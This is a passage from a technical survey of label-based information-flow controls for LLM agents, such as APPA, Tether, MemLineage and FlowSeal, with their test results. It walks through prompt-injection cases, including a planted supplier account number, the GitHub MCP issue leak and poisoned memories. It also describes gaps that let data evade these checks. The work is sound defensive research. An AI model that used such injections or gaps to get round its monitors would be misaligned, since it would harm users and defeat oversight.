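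The resulting guarantee is that a call that fails its label requirements can go ahead only if authorities approve it within the operator's limits, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads and writes. Kravchenko and colleagues distinguish this from non-interference, since approved calls may release secrets. The guarantee also depends on correct tool declarations and sensible limits. A model acting as an authority can make a mistake, which could do serious damage if its limits are broad.

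### Reading in a temporary branch

A child branch starts with a copy of the conversation and the parent's current label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could remove any restriction by opening a branch. Anything the child reads affects only the child's label, so the parent's label doesn't change if the agent discards the child. If the child returns an ordinary result, the parent's new label is the join of the parent's old label and the result's label.

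The agent has to open the branch before it reads the restricted data, because a branch opened afterwards inherits the taint. APPA's early check lets it do this. Alex's assistant could open a branch for the outsider's email, have the child report whether the email contains a meeting request, and discard everything else. The outsider could still make that answer wrong, as with a Boolean in FIDES.

Discarding a branch removes its text but doesn't undo its actions. If a child branch sent an email, the recipient still has it. APPA therefore keeps one record of completed actions for all branches, so the agent can't avoid a one-message limit by sending another copy from a new branch. Rulings don't pass between branches in either direction.

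### How much recovery helped

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks involving attacks on agents, and on Bench-Corp, 20 office scenarios they designed around APPA's features. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash each attempted every task five times with an ordinary prompt and five times with one that encouraged the model to follow instructions found in data. The ranges below cover all three models and both prompts.

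| System | AgentThreatBench: completed | Attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| Microsoft's framework, without hidden variables | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| Microsoft's framework, with hidden variables | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |
| Unprotected control | 83–98% | 12–67% | 88–93% | 30–38% |

The comparison with Microsoft's framework is weak evidence about label tracking in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the framework's policies and didn't include Bench-Corp's rules about exact recipients, required steps or one-time messages. The same limitation appeared in a separate test of customer messages. APPA blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries and completed 24 of 30 authorised ones, while both versions of the framework blocked all 60.

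A test with parts of APPA removed is more informative, because the rules stayed the same. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of Bench-Corp runs. Completion fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the tool for carrying out remedies. No attack succeeded in any version, so the checks were enough to stop these attacks, and the recovery features helped the agent complete more runs. The full version ran earlier than the other two, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences.

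On AgentThreatBench, APPA completed noticeably fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. It did worst on tasks with poisoned memory, completing 17 to 29 of 50 runs, depending on the model and prompt. About half of those failures came from three tasks where the scoring software required an exact phrase that APPA's correct but structured answers lacked. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, but those runs repeated only 44 task designs.

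### Why deleting the email is not enough

If the agent has already read restricted data in its main context, the obvious remedy is to delete it. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to pay a supplier, and the outsider's email claims that the supplier has a new account number. The conversation continues as follows:

| Message | Integrity | Can it stay in a trusted context? |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request to pay the supplier | T | Yes |
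| The outsider's email with the new account number | U | No |
| The assistant's note to use the new account | U | No |
| The supplier's last invoice, which the assistant then fetched | U | No |

If the software deletes only the email, the assistant's note still contains the outsider's account number. A tracker that recalculated the context label from the emails alone would mark the context as trusted and allow the payment. The software has to delete the note too, along with the invoice, because the assistant chose that invoice after reading the email. The assistant can fetch the invoice again once the context is clean.

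With the basic planner, restoring a trusted context therefore means returning to the point just before the email. Anything Alex has typed since then can stay, but it may no longer make sense. If he wrote "yes, do that", the proposal he was answering is gone. Similarly, to keep Priya's figures secret when answering Marco, the assistant has to remove her email and everything it wrote or fetched after reading it.

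*ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a recovery system in which a language model searches the history for the first step where a suspicious instruction entered, and the agent resumes from the last checkpoint before that step. With labels, the software could find where the context became untrusted without having to recognise an attack, but it would also discard the work that followed a harmless but untrusted email.

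Even a complete rollback of the conversation can leave traces elsewhere. Model servers often keep intermediate calculations, known as the KV cache, to avoid processing the same text again. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that this cache can still reflect text that a rollback has removed, so the server also has to discard the affected part of the cache. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should also cover summaries and anything else derived from the original data.

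Removing only the harmful words is less reliable. *AgentSentry* (2026) cleans a suspicious tool result and has the agent choose its next action again. Under the join rule, the cleaned text would still be untrusted, because an outsider wrote what remains. *memorywire* (2026) reports that no automatic method in its tests could remove an instruction embedded in a legitimate agent memory without also destroying the useful fact.

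### Starting again with what can be checked

*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent tries again after a refusal. In the tests, one agent sent instructions to a second agent, which wrote code, and an attacker added an unauthorised instruction to the message. When a check rejected the resulting program, the researchers tried several ways to continue.

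Leaving the message and the rejected program in the context rarely worked. With the model Qwen3.5-9B and a single sending agent, only 0.6% of attempts on a standard set of programming tasks produced a correct program without unauthorised effects. Dropping the message raised this to 84%. But when the message also contained information the programmer needed, the success rate after dropping it was only 18.5%.

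Their own method raised that to 63%. It checks each claim in the message against records the platform maintains, then builds a new context from the values in those records, leaving out the original message and the rejected program. In Alex's case, the assistant could take the supplier's account number from the company's own records instead of the email. This works only if a trusted copy exists. If the email is the only source of the number, someone has to verify or endorse it.

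### Summaries and label decay

When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, many agents use compaction, in which a model writes a summary to replace the earlier messages. Like anything else the model writes, the summary gets a label that is the join of the labels on everything the model read. Even a one-line summary can contain the outsider's account number, and a summary that doesn't mention him may omit something because his email told the model to.

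Some software gives summaries more authority than the text they came from. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted their summaries as user messages. A safeguard that derives the agent's permissions from the user's messages can then treat an outsider's data as the user's request. The models often marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted facts, such as a false account number. In Microsoft's framework, a summary that a developer inserted without a label would also be trusted by default.

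Fei and colleagues propose keeping the user's messages word for word, with a cryptographic code that proves where they came from. The agent still reads the summary, but the safeguard reads only the authenticated messages. A label tracker could also have a model summarise the trusted messages without showing it the others. That summary would stay trusted, and a second summary of the untrusted messages could go into a hidden variable. Separate summaries would help most in agents that already keep untrusted text out of the planner's context, because the basic planner has few trusted messages left to summarise.

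Compaction alone wouldn't justify the label decay that Microsoft is considering, because an account number copied through five summaries is as dangerous as the original. But information can stop being secret because of events outside the conversation. Once Alex's company publishes the quarterly results, the software can relabel Priya's figures as public. A summary that also draws on Marco's private message would still carry his restriction.

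## Keeping labels across files, memory, subagents and sessions

The software can check a label only if the label stays with the text, and agents often save text in places that don't store labels. Suppose the outsider's email gives an account number for a supplier, and the assistant saves it in a note. The note is untrusted, like the email. On Thursday, Alex starts a new session and asks the assistant to pay the supplier. If the note has no label and the software trusts unlabelled memories, the integrity rule will allow a payment to the outsider's account.

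To prevent this, the software has to store a label with everything the agent writes, and join that label to the context label of any agent that reads the item later. Costa and colleagues' loop already does this for the items its tools read and change, but the labels also have to outlast the program that runs the loop. For the supplier note, each boundary needs the following:

| Where the note goes | What the software stores | What it does when an agent reads the note |
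|---|---|---|
| A file | A label for the file, kept outside the file | Joins the label to the reader's context label |
| The agent's memory | A label, the source, and any earlier memories the note is based on | Does the same for each memory it retrieves |
| Another agent | A label on the message | Starts the other agent with that label, and labels its answer too |
| A later session | All of the above, on disk | Reloads the labels before the agent reads anything |

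A note's label has to be stored separately from its text, because a model might drop the words "from an unverified email" when it shortens the note, and an outsider could write "verified" at the top of a message.

### Files and the commands that change them

Files are harder to track if the assistant can use a terminal. A tool called "save note" has one known effect, but a single shell command can start a script that reads ten files, changes two and contacts a website. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that works beneath the agent. The monitor runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls (requests to the operating system) and holds any network requests at a local proxy. If the policy allows everything the command did, the monitor keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

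Tether's labels combine four levels of secrecy, Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, with two levels of trust, Trusted ⊑ Untrusted. It keeps one label for the agent's context and one for each file:

| What the command does | How the labels change |
|---|---|
| Shows a file to the agent | The context label joins the file's label |
| Writes the agent's own text to a file | The file's label joins the context label |
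| Copies a file | The copy takes the original's label, and the context label stays the same |
| Combines several files | The result takes the join of their labels |

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with a sensitive list of servers, and tries the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the file now contains the sensitive list. Labels also follow data through temporary files, so the supplier note would stay untrusted if the assistant renamed it or copied it into another folder.

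System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which parts of one file ended up in another. If a script reads one file and then writes a second, Tether assumes that the second depends on the first. This can be too restrictive. For example, a command that searches a whole disk for a word opens every secret file on it, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

The published rules also seem to miss text that the agent types into a command. They treat a command that reads one file and writes another as a copy, so the new file doesn't take the context label, even if the agent wrote some of the new text in the command itself. After reading the outsider's email, the assistant could use such a command to insert his account number into a trusted payment template, and the result would still count as trusted. Secret text could end up in a file that isn't labeled secret in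 the same way. The example policy guards against this for uploads by checking the context label as well as the file's, but that check doesn't help in a new session that starts with a clean context.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language and label rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule to a policy can't undo a denial, and that a refused action leaves every label unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the policy used in their experiments, which hold for any number of actions. Two of these are that Secret data never enters the context of an agent that starts without any, and that an agent can't gain administrator privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data.

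The proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and don't cover the code that recognises a copy from system calls. To test that code, the researchers generated random chains of file operations and had another agent try to get around the monitor. The attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name.

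The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could track, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a model to judge each command, caught 89.2% of the same attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs when given the same policy.

These attacks exclude any that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but can't follow. They also exclude harmful edits to files the agent was allowed to change, because recognising those requires judging the content. The researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may make more mistakes on new tasks.

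### A forecast that crosses two sessions

Cai and colleagues give an example of a label that has to persist for several days. An agent stores a confidential forecast that a project's revenue will be $84.6 million. Three days later, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure. Each session's log contains only part of this path, an ordinary save in the first and an ordinary retrieval in the second.

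When the agent stores the forecast, NeuroTaint, their auditing tool, saves the label beside it as metadata. At the end of the session, NeuroTaint also saves its full list of labels and a provenance graph, in which each node is a tool call and each edge is a flow of labelled data. The next session loads the list and the graph. When the agent retrieves the forecast, NeuroTaint reattaches the label and extends the graph, which then runs from the original save to the report. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm, because NeuroTaint waits for the report and then estimates whether the forecast influenced it.

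A label beside the data is enough for a policy check, and it survives a crash before the session ends. The graph is more useful afterwards, for a reviewer tracing how the figure got into the report. But NeuroTaint's labels record only the source and a confidence score. To stop Marco from seeing Priya's sales figures in a later session, the software would also have to save the list of people allowed to read her email.

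### Reusing a result without reading it

Restoring the label would stop Thursday's payment, but the assistant still has to find the right note. If the planner reads the outsider's text to find it, a planted instruction can influence the plan. Girrens and Wang avoid this in SPA by storing the value, its label, and a description for the planner separately. The description covers the value's format, why the agent fetched it, what it represents, and which request led to it. The planner writes the purpose and meaning before any tool runs, so a tool's result can't alter them.

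Suppose that on Monday a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it:

1. The planner reads the description of Monday's invoice and writes a complete plan, with one step that retrieves the invoice and another that pays it.
2. Before any step runs, ordinary code looks up the invoice's saved label and follows it through the plan.
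3. The payment tool requires trusted input and the account number is untrusted, so the code rejects the plan.

SPA then ends the request. It doesn't tell the planner why the plan failed, because a planner that could keep revising its plan might eventually find a version that passed. The user has to make a new request or pay the invoice some other way.

Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, with GPT-5.4 nano as the planner. They planted the attacks at the start of each conversation.

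| What the planner saw | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved values | No | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | No | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | Yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Attacks rarely succeeded even without label checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much security the checks add. Girrens and Wang call the attack a weak probe of delayed injection. In two of the runs counted as successful attacks despite the checks, SPA had already rejected the plan. On the original single-request tasks, the checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

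When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, the later plan used the descriptions to retrieve it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Most of the lost tasks were due to the checks, which stopped about 45% of runs. SPA rejects a call if any of its arguments is less trusted than the tool requires. If the email tool requires trusted input, Alex can't forward the outsider's message even to a recipient he names himself. Costa and colleagues suggest separate rules for recipient and body, which would allow it. Girrens and Wang list requirements for individual arguments as a possible improvement.

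### Memories based on other memories

Many agents write their own memories, such as summaries of what they have read. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores each memory with its writer, a trust level, the earlier entries it is based on (its parents), a weight for each parent's influence, and a digital signature. The signature shows that nobody has changed the entry since its writer saved it. The supplier note would pass this check because the assistant did write and sign it, and only the list of parents links the note to the outsider's email.

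The trust levels run from 0 for trusted data to 3 for data from outside. A new entry *e* takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

trust(*e*) = max {trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *e* and *w*(*p*, *e*) > τ}.

This rule also covers merged memories. Suppose the software combines Alex's own note that the supplier delivers on Fridays with the assistant's note about the new account. If both notes count as parents, the whole merged entry is untrusted, including the delivery day. If the software also keeps the original notes, the assistant can still use Alex's as trusted. MemLineage doesn't track secrecy, so a memory that merges Priya's and Marco's emails would also need a reader list limited to people who are on both emails' lists.

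The simplest weighting gives every entry in the model's context a weight of 1, which is the join rule again. MemLineage can also use a judge model, or the main model's attention, to give lower weights to entries that mattered less. More memories then stay trusted, but errors in the weights can build up. In one simulation, the first summary in a chain had a weight of 0.9, and each later weight was 0.7 times the one before. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label lasted through four summaries and was lost at the fifth, where the weight was about 0.22. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of that length.

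MemLineage can also miss the combined influence of many weak sources. If a summary draws a little from each of 20 untrusted emails and no weight is above the threshold, MemLineage labels the summary trusted by default. An operator can change that default to untrusted, but the default doesn't apply if the summary also has one trusted parent with a weight above the threshold. In that case, the rule ignores all 20 emails.

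When the agent requests a sensitive action, MemLineage checks the memories referenced in the action's arguments. It can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace an untrusted argument with a trusted one, such as the account number on a verified bill. A memory that led the agent to make a payment but supplied none of its details might pass this check.

In the main test, a script played the agent's part across two sessions. It summarised an outside document into memory, then retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the email was sent. MemLineage kept the link to the document and blocked the email. With a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent carried out the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Twenty trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 16% for MemLineage.

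The main test gave every parent a weight of 1, so it doesn't measure how well the judge works. Signing and checking an entry took less than a millisecond, but using the judge adds a model call each time the agent saves something.

### When a search mixes sources

Agents often keep memories in a vector store, a database that converts each text into a list of numbers and returns the entries closest in meaning to a query. A search for the supplier's account number might return Alex's own note, an old invoice and the outsider's email. MemLineage marks each result with its trust level, but these labels cover only the text of the results, not their order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, treats memories as evidence that a reviewer may later need to trace, and argues that agents should record the context in which they retrieved each memory as well as its source.

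The order matters because the search returns only the best few matches. Suppose it returns five, and the software then removes the untrusted ones. An outsider who sends Alex five emails about supplier accounts could fill all five places and push Alex's note into sixth. The assistant would get no results and respond as if Alex had never saved the number. Its context would still count as trusted, even though the outsider's emails had kept the note out of it.

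Under Costa and colleagues' rule, a tool's result takes the label of every stored item the tool may read. For a search of a mixed store, that is the join of all the labels in the store, so one email from an outsider would make every search untrusted. Filtering before ranking avoids both problems. The software can search only trusted entries when the assistant needs a trusted answer, and only entries Marco may read when it is writing to Marco. A separate store for each label also works if there are few labels, but with many different reader lists, it is easier to keep one store and filter each search by label. The filter has to be ordinary code that the planner can't switch off.

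### Handing work to another agent

An agent can pass part of its work to a subagent, which has its own context and tools. The parent's model writes the task, so the task has the parent's context label, and the subagent has to start with at least that label. The subagent's answer has the subagent's context label, which the software joins with the parent's, as it would for a tool result.

If the software passes the task to a subagent without a label, the subagent can do things the parent can't. Microsoft's framework, for example, would treat an unlabelled task as trusted by default. After reading the outsider's email, the assistant could ask a subagent to pay the new account, and the subagent would treat the request as trusted.

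Subagents can reduce label creep if used carefully. Suppose the assistant starts one for each email before reading any of them. The subagents for Priya's and Marco's emails can each reply to the sender, because neither has read the other's email. The outsider's subagent can't send anything, but that doesn't stop the other two from replying. If all three return full summaries, the parent ends up with the label (U, {Alex}), as if it had read the emails itself. The parent receives much less information if each returns only "replied" or "needs Alex", but even that short answer needs a label.

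The child branches in Kravchenko and colleagues' APPA implement this rule, except that a child can return one value from a fixed set without changing the parent's context label. The value keeps its own label, which APPA checks if the parent later passes the value to a tool, but the value can still influence the parent's other decisions.

Another company's agent may send no labels, or labels that Alex's company has no reason to trust. Ouyang and Hou treat messages from agents on computers outside the operator's control as external data. A signature would show which agent sent a message, but not whether that agent had tracked its sources properly.

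APPA can also record that a label is unknown. The data then carries a list of its unlabelled sources until a check needs their trust level or readers. When one does, operator-approved code tries to work out the missing label, which can't be more permissive than a set limit. If it can't find one, the check fails. This would suit files and memories from before the company started tracking labels, because nobody has to label them all in advance.

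### When permissions change

Saved reader lists go out of date, and a list that combines several sources is especially hard to correct. Suppose the assistant writes a summary based on Priya's email and a file that Alex, Priya and Marco can read. The summary's reader list is {Alex, Priya}, because Marco can't read the email. A month later, Priya shares the email with him. He can now read both sources, but the saved list still excludes him and doesn't show that the email was the reason.

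If the software saves the identity of each source, it can look up who may read each one now and intersect those lists. If a source no longer exists, blocking the message and asking Alex is safer than relying on the old list.

Trust in a source can also change. If Alex's company discovers that an attacker has been using Marco's account since March, every memory based on Marco's mail from that period needs a new label. The software can find those memories, and the summaries and files that came from them, using MemLineage's lists of parents or NeuroTaint's graph. Without such a record, the company would have to distrust everything the assistant had saved since March.

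Facts can also go out of date while their labels are still correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends recording when a memory is valid and whether it conflicts with another. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that tracks what currently holds, built on a ledger of where each entry came from. The two records need to be used together, because if the newest statement always replaces the old one, the outsider's email will overwrite the supplier's real account number. The software should keep using the trusted number until Alex, or someone else with the authority, confirms the change.

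## Stopping confidential data from leaving

A reader list protects data only if the software checks the list everywhere data can leave. An agent can disclose data through outgoing email or, less obviously, through a tool that seems only to read or the way an application displays the agent's answer.

### The ways out

| Way out | Who may see the data | What the software has to check |
|---|---|---|
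| Email, chat message or invitation | The recipients | Whether every recipient may read the content |
| Public comment or post | Everyone | Whether the content is public |
| Shared file | Everyone with access to the file | Whether they may all read what the file contains |
| Web search or page request | Whoever runs the site | Whether the query or address is public |
| Link or image in a displayed answer | Whoever runs the linked site | The answer itself, before the application displays it |
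| Choice, order, number and timing of calls | Anyone who can observe the effects | Checks on content don't cover this |

Suppose Alex asks how analysts might react to Priya's figures, and the assistant includes the sales total in a web search. The query gives the figure to the search company, but a developer might exempt the search from checks because it changes nothing. Microsoft suggests a rule based on MCP's tool annotations. A tool that only reads, and reads only from a closed system, may always run, while a tool that reads from the outside world may run only if all its arguments are public. With the basic planner, every argument inherits the context label, so once the assistant has read Priya's email, this rule stops it from looking up even a restaurant.

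A web address can carry data too, since the whole request goes to the site's server. If the assistant's answer contains an image whose address includes the sales total, Alex's chat program may automatically request the image to display it. The server then receives the total without a tool call or a click, so a check that runs only before tool calls misses it. Microsoft proposes treating displayed links as public channels unless the site is on an approved list. Costa and colleagues added a similar precaution to their readers rule. A message fails the check if it contains a link from an untrusted source, even when every recipient may read the text.

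The call to share an existing file contains only the file's name and the new reader's address. Neither is necessarily secret, so the software has to look up the label stored for the file's contents. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues checked only whether the decision to share a file came from a trusted context. That check stops an outsider from triggering the call, but it doesn't stop the assistant from sharing the wrong file by mistake.

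Leaks through the pattern of an agent's calls are the hardest to stop, because a call can reveal a secret without containing any secret text, as with Alex's chat status.

### The permitted-flow rule

Kolluri and colleagues call the readers rule the permitted-flow rule. If *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set of people who will receive it, the software permits the call only when

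*R* ⊆ *S*.

In lattice notation, this is *S* ⊑ *R*, because a shorter reader list is more restrictive. For a public comment, *R* is everyone, so only public data passes.

In the inbox example, if the agent replies to Marco after reading both colleagues' emails, *S* = {Alex} and *R* = {Marco}, so the software stops the reply. The rule depends only on the data and the recipients, so it applies whether the message resulted from an attack, a misunderstanding or an attempt to be helpful.

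The check fails if even one recipient is unauthorised. If the assistant quotes Priya's email in a reply to her and copies in Marco, *R* is {Priya, Marco} and *S* is {Alex, Priya}. Refusing the call and naming Marco as the reason is better than dropping him and sending the reply only to Priya, because Alex might then believe that Marco had received it.

### A summary for Alex's manager

Now suppose Alex asks the assistant to summarise Priya's email and send the summary to his manager. Only Alex and Priya are permitted to read the summary, so the permitted-flow rule blocks the assistant from sending it. But people often pass on information like this, and Alex may well be entitled to do so. Sending the summary means declassifying it, so the software needs a rule for when the assistant may declassify data.

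Robust declassification permits a release beyond the reader list only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. Kolluri and colleagues implement this by letting a tool that sends data out run if the call satisfies either the permitted-flow rule or the trusted-action rule, which requires a trusted context. Microsoft gives an example policy for posting to a Teams channel:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
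2. Otherwise, if every member of the channel may read the text, allow it.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and identify the people who would newly see the text.

Under this policy, the summary goes to Alex's manager without Alex's approval as long as the planner hasn't read the outsider's email. If it has, Alex has to approve the message, so an instruction planted in the email can't cause the release by itself.

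Costa and colleagues argue that releases from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That is reasonable where attackers are concerned, but a model can also misjudge what its user wants. If Alex's company trusts mail between colleagues, the context is still trusted after the assistant has read Priya's and Marco's emails. The policy that lets the summary go to the manager then also lets the sales figures go to Marco, which is the leak Microsoft uses to explain reader lists. The labels can't distinguish the two messages, which differ only in that Alex asked for one of them. In both cases the context is trusted and the recipient isn't on the list.

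A stricter version would ask Alex about a release from a trusted context and refuse one from an untrusted context. The table compares this version with the other combinations. In the last column, Priya's text comes from a hidden variable that kept its own label.

| Policy | Figures to Marco, trusted context | Summary to the manager, trusted context | Planted request to forward Priya's email, untrusted context | Priya's own text back to her, untrusted context |
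|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow only | Block | Block | Block | Allow |
| Trusted action or permitted flow | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Trusted action and permitted flow | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Permitted flow, or Alex's approval in a trusted context | Ask | Ask | Block | Allow |

Costa and colleagues used the second policy in their AgentDojo tests for email, chat messages, new calendar events and additions to files. They required both rules for only one tool, which adds participants to an existing calendar event. The second policy interrupts Alex least and suits an agent whose user wants protection mainly from outsiders. Where colleagues have secrets from one another, as they do in Alex's inbox, the extra question in the last row is worth asking.

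### The GitHub case, label by label

In the GitHub attack, a public issue makes a coding agent publish data from private repositories. Stopping it takes both kinds of label. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that the attack worked through GitHub's official MCP server. Willison identified it as a case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers considered the leak an architectural problem, not a flaw in the server's code. A developer who checked each action could prevent the leak, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow".

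With Microsoft's labels for GitHub data and a single context label, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Step | Label on the new message | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks the agent to handle open issues | T, public | T, public |
| The agent reads the attacker's issue | U, public | U, public |
| The agent reads a private repository | U, private | U, private |
| The agent requests a comment on the public issue | U, private | The check stops the call |

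The private files are trusted in the repository, but they reach the planner labeled untrusted because the agent chose to read them after reading the issue. The comment then fails both rules. It isn't a permitted flow because it would show private text to everyone, and robust declassification doesn't apply because the context is untrusted.

Changing either part of the context label would let the comment through. If the developer asked for public release notes based on private code and the agent read no issues, the context would be (T, private), and the trusted-action rule would allow the post. If the agent had read only the attacker's issue, the context would be (U, public), and the comment would be a permitted flow. The attacker could then still make the agent post nonsense, but not private data.

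Labels in the tool results don't stop anything unless other code acts on them. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, GitHub's label package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces the policy. An agent that connects to the labelled server without enforcement would still post the comment.

GitHub (2025) has also added defences that don't depend on a context label. Its Lockdown mode restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories, which would interrupt the attack at its second step but also keep the agent from helping with many bug reports from strangers. Developers can also enable only the tools they need. An agent without a commenting tool couldn't complete the attack's last step, but it couldn't answer anyone in public either. Label checks let the agent read the issue and post comments, and intervene only when the context also contains private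 data.

### When the recipient is the attacker

An attacker can also ask the agent for private data in a misleading way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tests three such attacks, none of which relies on planted commands. One makes the disclosure look like ordinary shared work, another lets the attacker infer facts from what the agent leaves unchanged, and the third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels.

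The researchers first tried the attacks on a detailed defensive prompt, which tells the model to verify who is asking and to get the data owner's consent before sharing anything. Older attacks had extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items from an agent with this prompt, but the new ones extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. The prompt is weak because the model follows the consent procedure only if it recognises that someone is requesting information. With an even more elaborate prompt, the agent still leaked 39.7% to 69.7%.

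The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, moves the decision to run a check into code. Before the agent starts, the operator registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it, either by hand or from existing access lists. FlowSeal then keeps a taint set, a list of the individual records that may have influenced what the agent writes. The paper describes tool results adding records to this set, but FlowSeal also puts every registered record in it at the start, so a record counts as a possible influence even if the agent hasn't read it. A summary of two records becomes a new record that only people with permission for both may receive.

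When the agent tries to write or share something, the code works through these steps:

1. If the destination is on the trusted list, send the content.
2. If it is on the untrusted list, block the call.
3. If it is unknown, find the tainted records that it may not receive. If there are none, send the content.
4. Otherwise, give those records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

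If *c* is the content and *d* the destination, the release condition is

label(*c*) ⊑ label(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE.

The first part is the permitted-flow rule, and the second is an exception that applies if a model allows it. The paper proves that a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination only if this model makes a mistake.

When an owner agrees to a release, FlowSeal is supposed to trust the recipient for those records only. But the published algorithm allows anything to be sent to a trusted destination without checking the records. If a developer implemented consent by adding Marco to the general trusted list, Priya's permission to show him one figure would allow all her records to be sent to him.

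### How much the final check matters

FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5% for the attack disguised as shared work, from 75.6% to 2.3% for the attack based on unchanged entries, and from 43.8% to 2.2% for the two-channel attack. (The 43.8% figure is from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 38.5%.) The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The leak rates below are for the shared-work attack.

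| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed consent prompt alone | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| FlowSeal without the code that intercepts calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| FlowSeal with a final check that always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| FlowSeal with a final check that always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The version that always blocks is close to a plain label check. In these tests, every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent, so the agent couldn't send even general advice and completed no tasks. All of FlowSeal's usefulness in this setting therefore comes from the model in the last step.

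The checker's task is easier than the agent's. Code calls it every time, and it receives only the records and the draft, not the attacker's messages. Still, an attacker can influence the draft. The threat model excludes prompt injection, so the tests don't show whether text planted in a draft could cause the checker to answer SAFE.

The version that always blocks had a 1.3% leak rate, though nothing should have reached an unknown recipient. Either the code failed to block a path or the model that scored the leaks made mistakes, so differences of about one percentage point in these results mean little.

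In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack based on unchanged entries leaked 34.7% of the items from an agent with PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model only advises the agent. It leaked none from an agent with FlowSeal. In one of the simulated tests, FlowSeal let a health detail out because nobody had registered it as sensitive, so there was no record to compare with the message.

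### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

In the FIDES loop published by Costa and colleagues, code checks the policy before every tool call (Algorithm 4), however the model interprets the task. This contradicts the claim in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that the language model does all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to the same attacks.

Suppose Marco disguises his question as shared work, and the assistant tries to write Priya's figures on a page he can read. The text has the reader list {Alex}, so the permitted-flow rule blocks the call even if the model treats it as just filling in a form.

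FIDES could still leak the figures if the company trusts Marco's mail and the operator uses the weak "trusted action or permitted flow" policy, which would let the call pass. The attack based on unchanged entries is also a risk, because Costa and colleagues' policy for deleting emails and files checks only whether the context is trusted. To catch that attack, an operator would have to treat an edit or deletion on a shared page as a message to everyone who can see the page. Better prompts wouldn't close these gaps in the policies. The FlowSeal researchers didn't run FIDES in their comparison because they considered its purpose different and couldn't connect it to their benchmark.

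### Paraphrases and false blocks

A text filter searches the outgoing message for secrets, such as the sales total or phrases that resemble Priya's email. If the assistant tells Marco that "nobody here is planning a celebration", the filter finds no number and little similarity, but Marco learns that the quarter went badly. A label check stops the message because the assistant wrote it after reading Priya's email. The check doesn't depend on the wording, so it would also catch a translation or a code word.

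FlowSeal gives up part of this advantage to complete more tasks. Its taint set ensures that the final model compares the message with the right records, but that model still has to recognise the secret in the text. The researchers report that its most common failure is missing a paraphrased secret. They also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, all of which a plain label check would stop.

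Ignoring the wording also blocks harmless messages, such as a note telling Marco that Alex is free for lunch on Thursday. FlowSeal would probably let that note through, but it has false blocks too. For example, it sometimes stops a message that names a protected record without revealing its contents.

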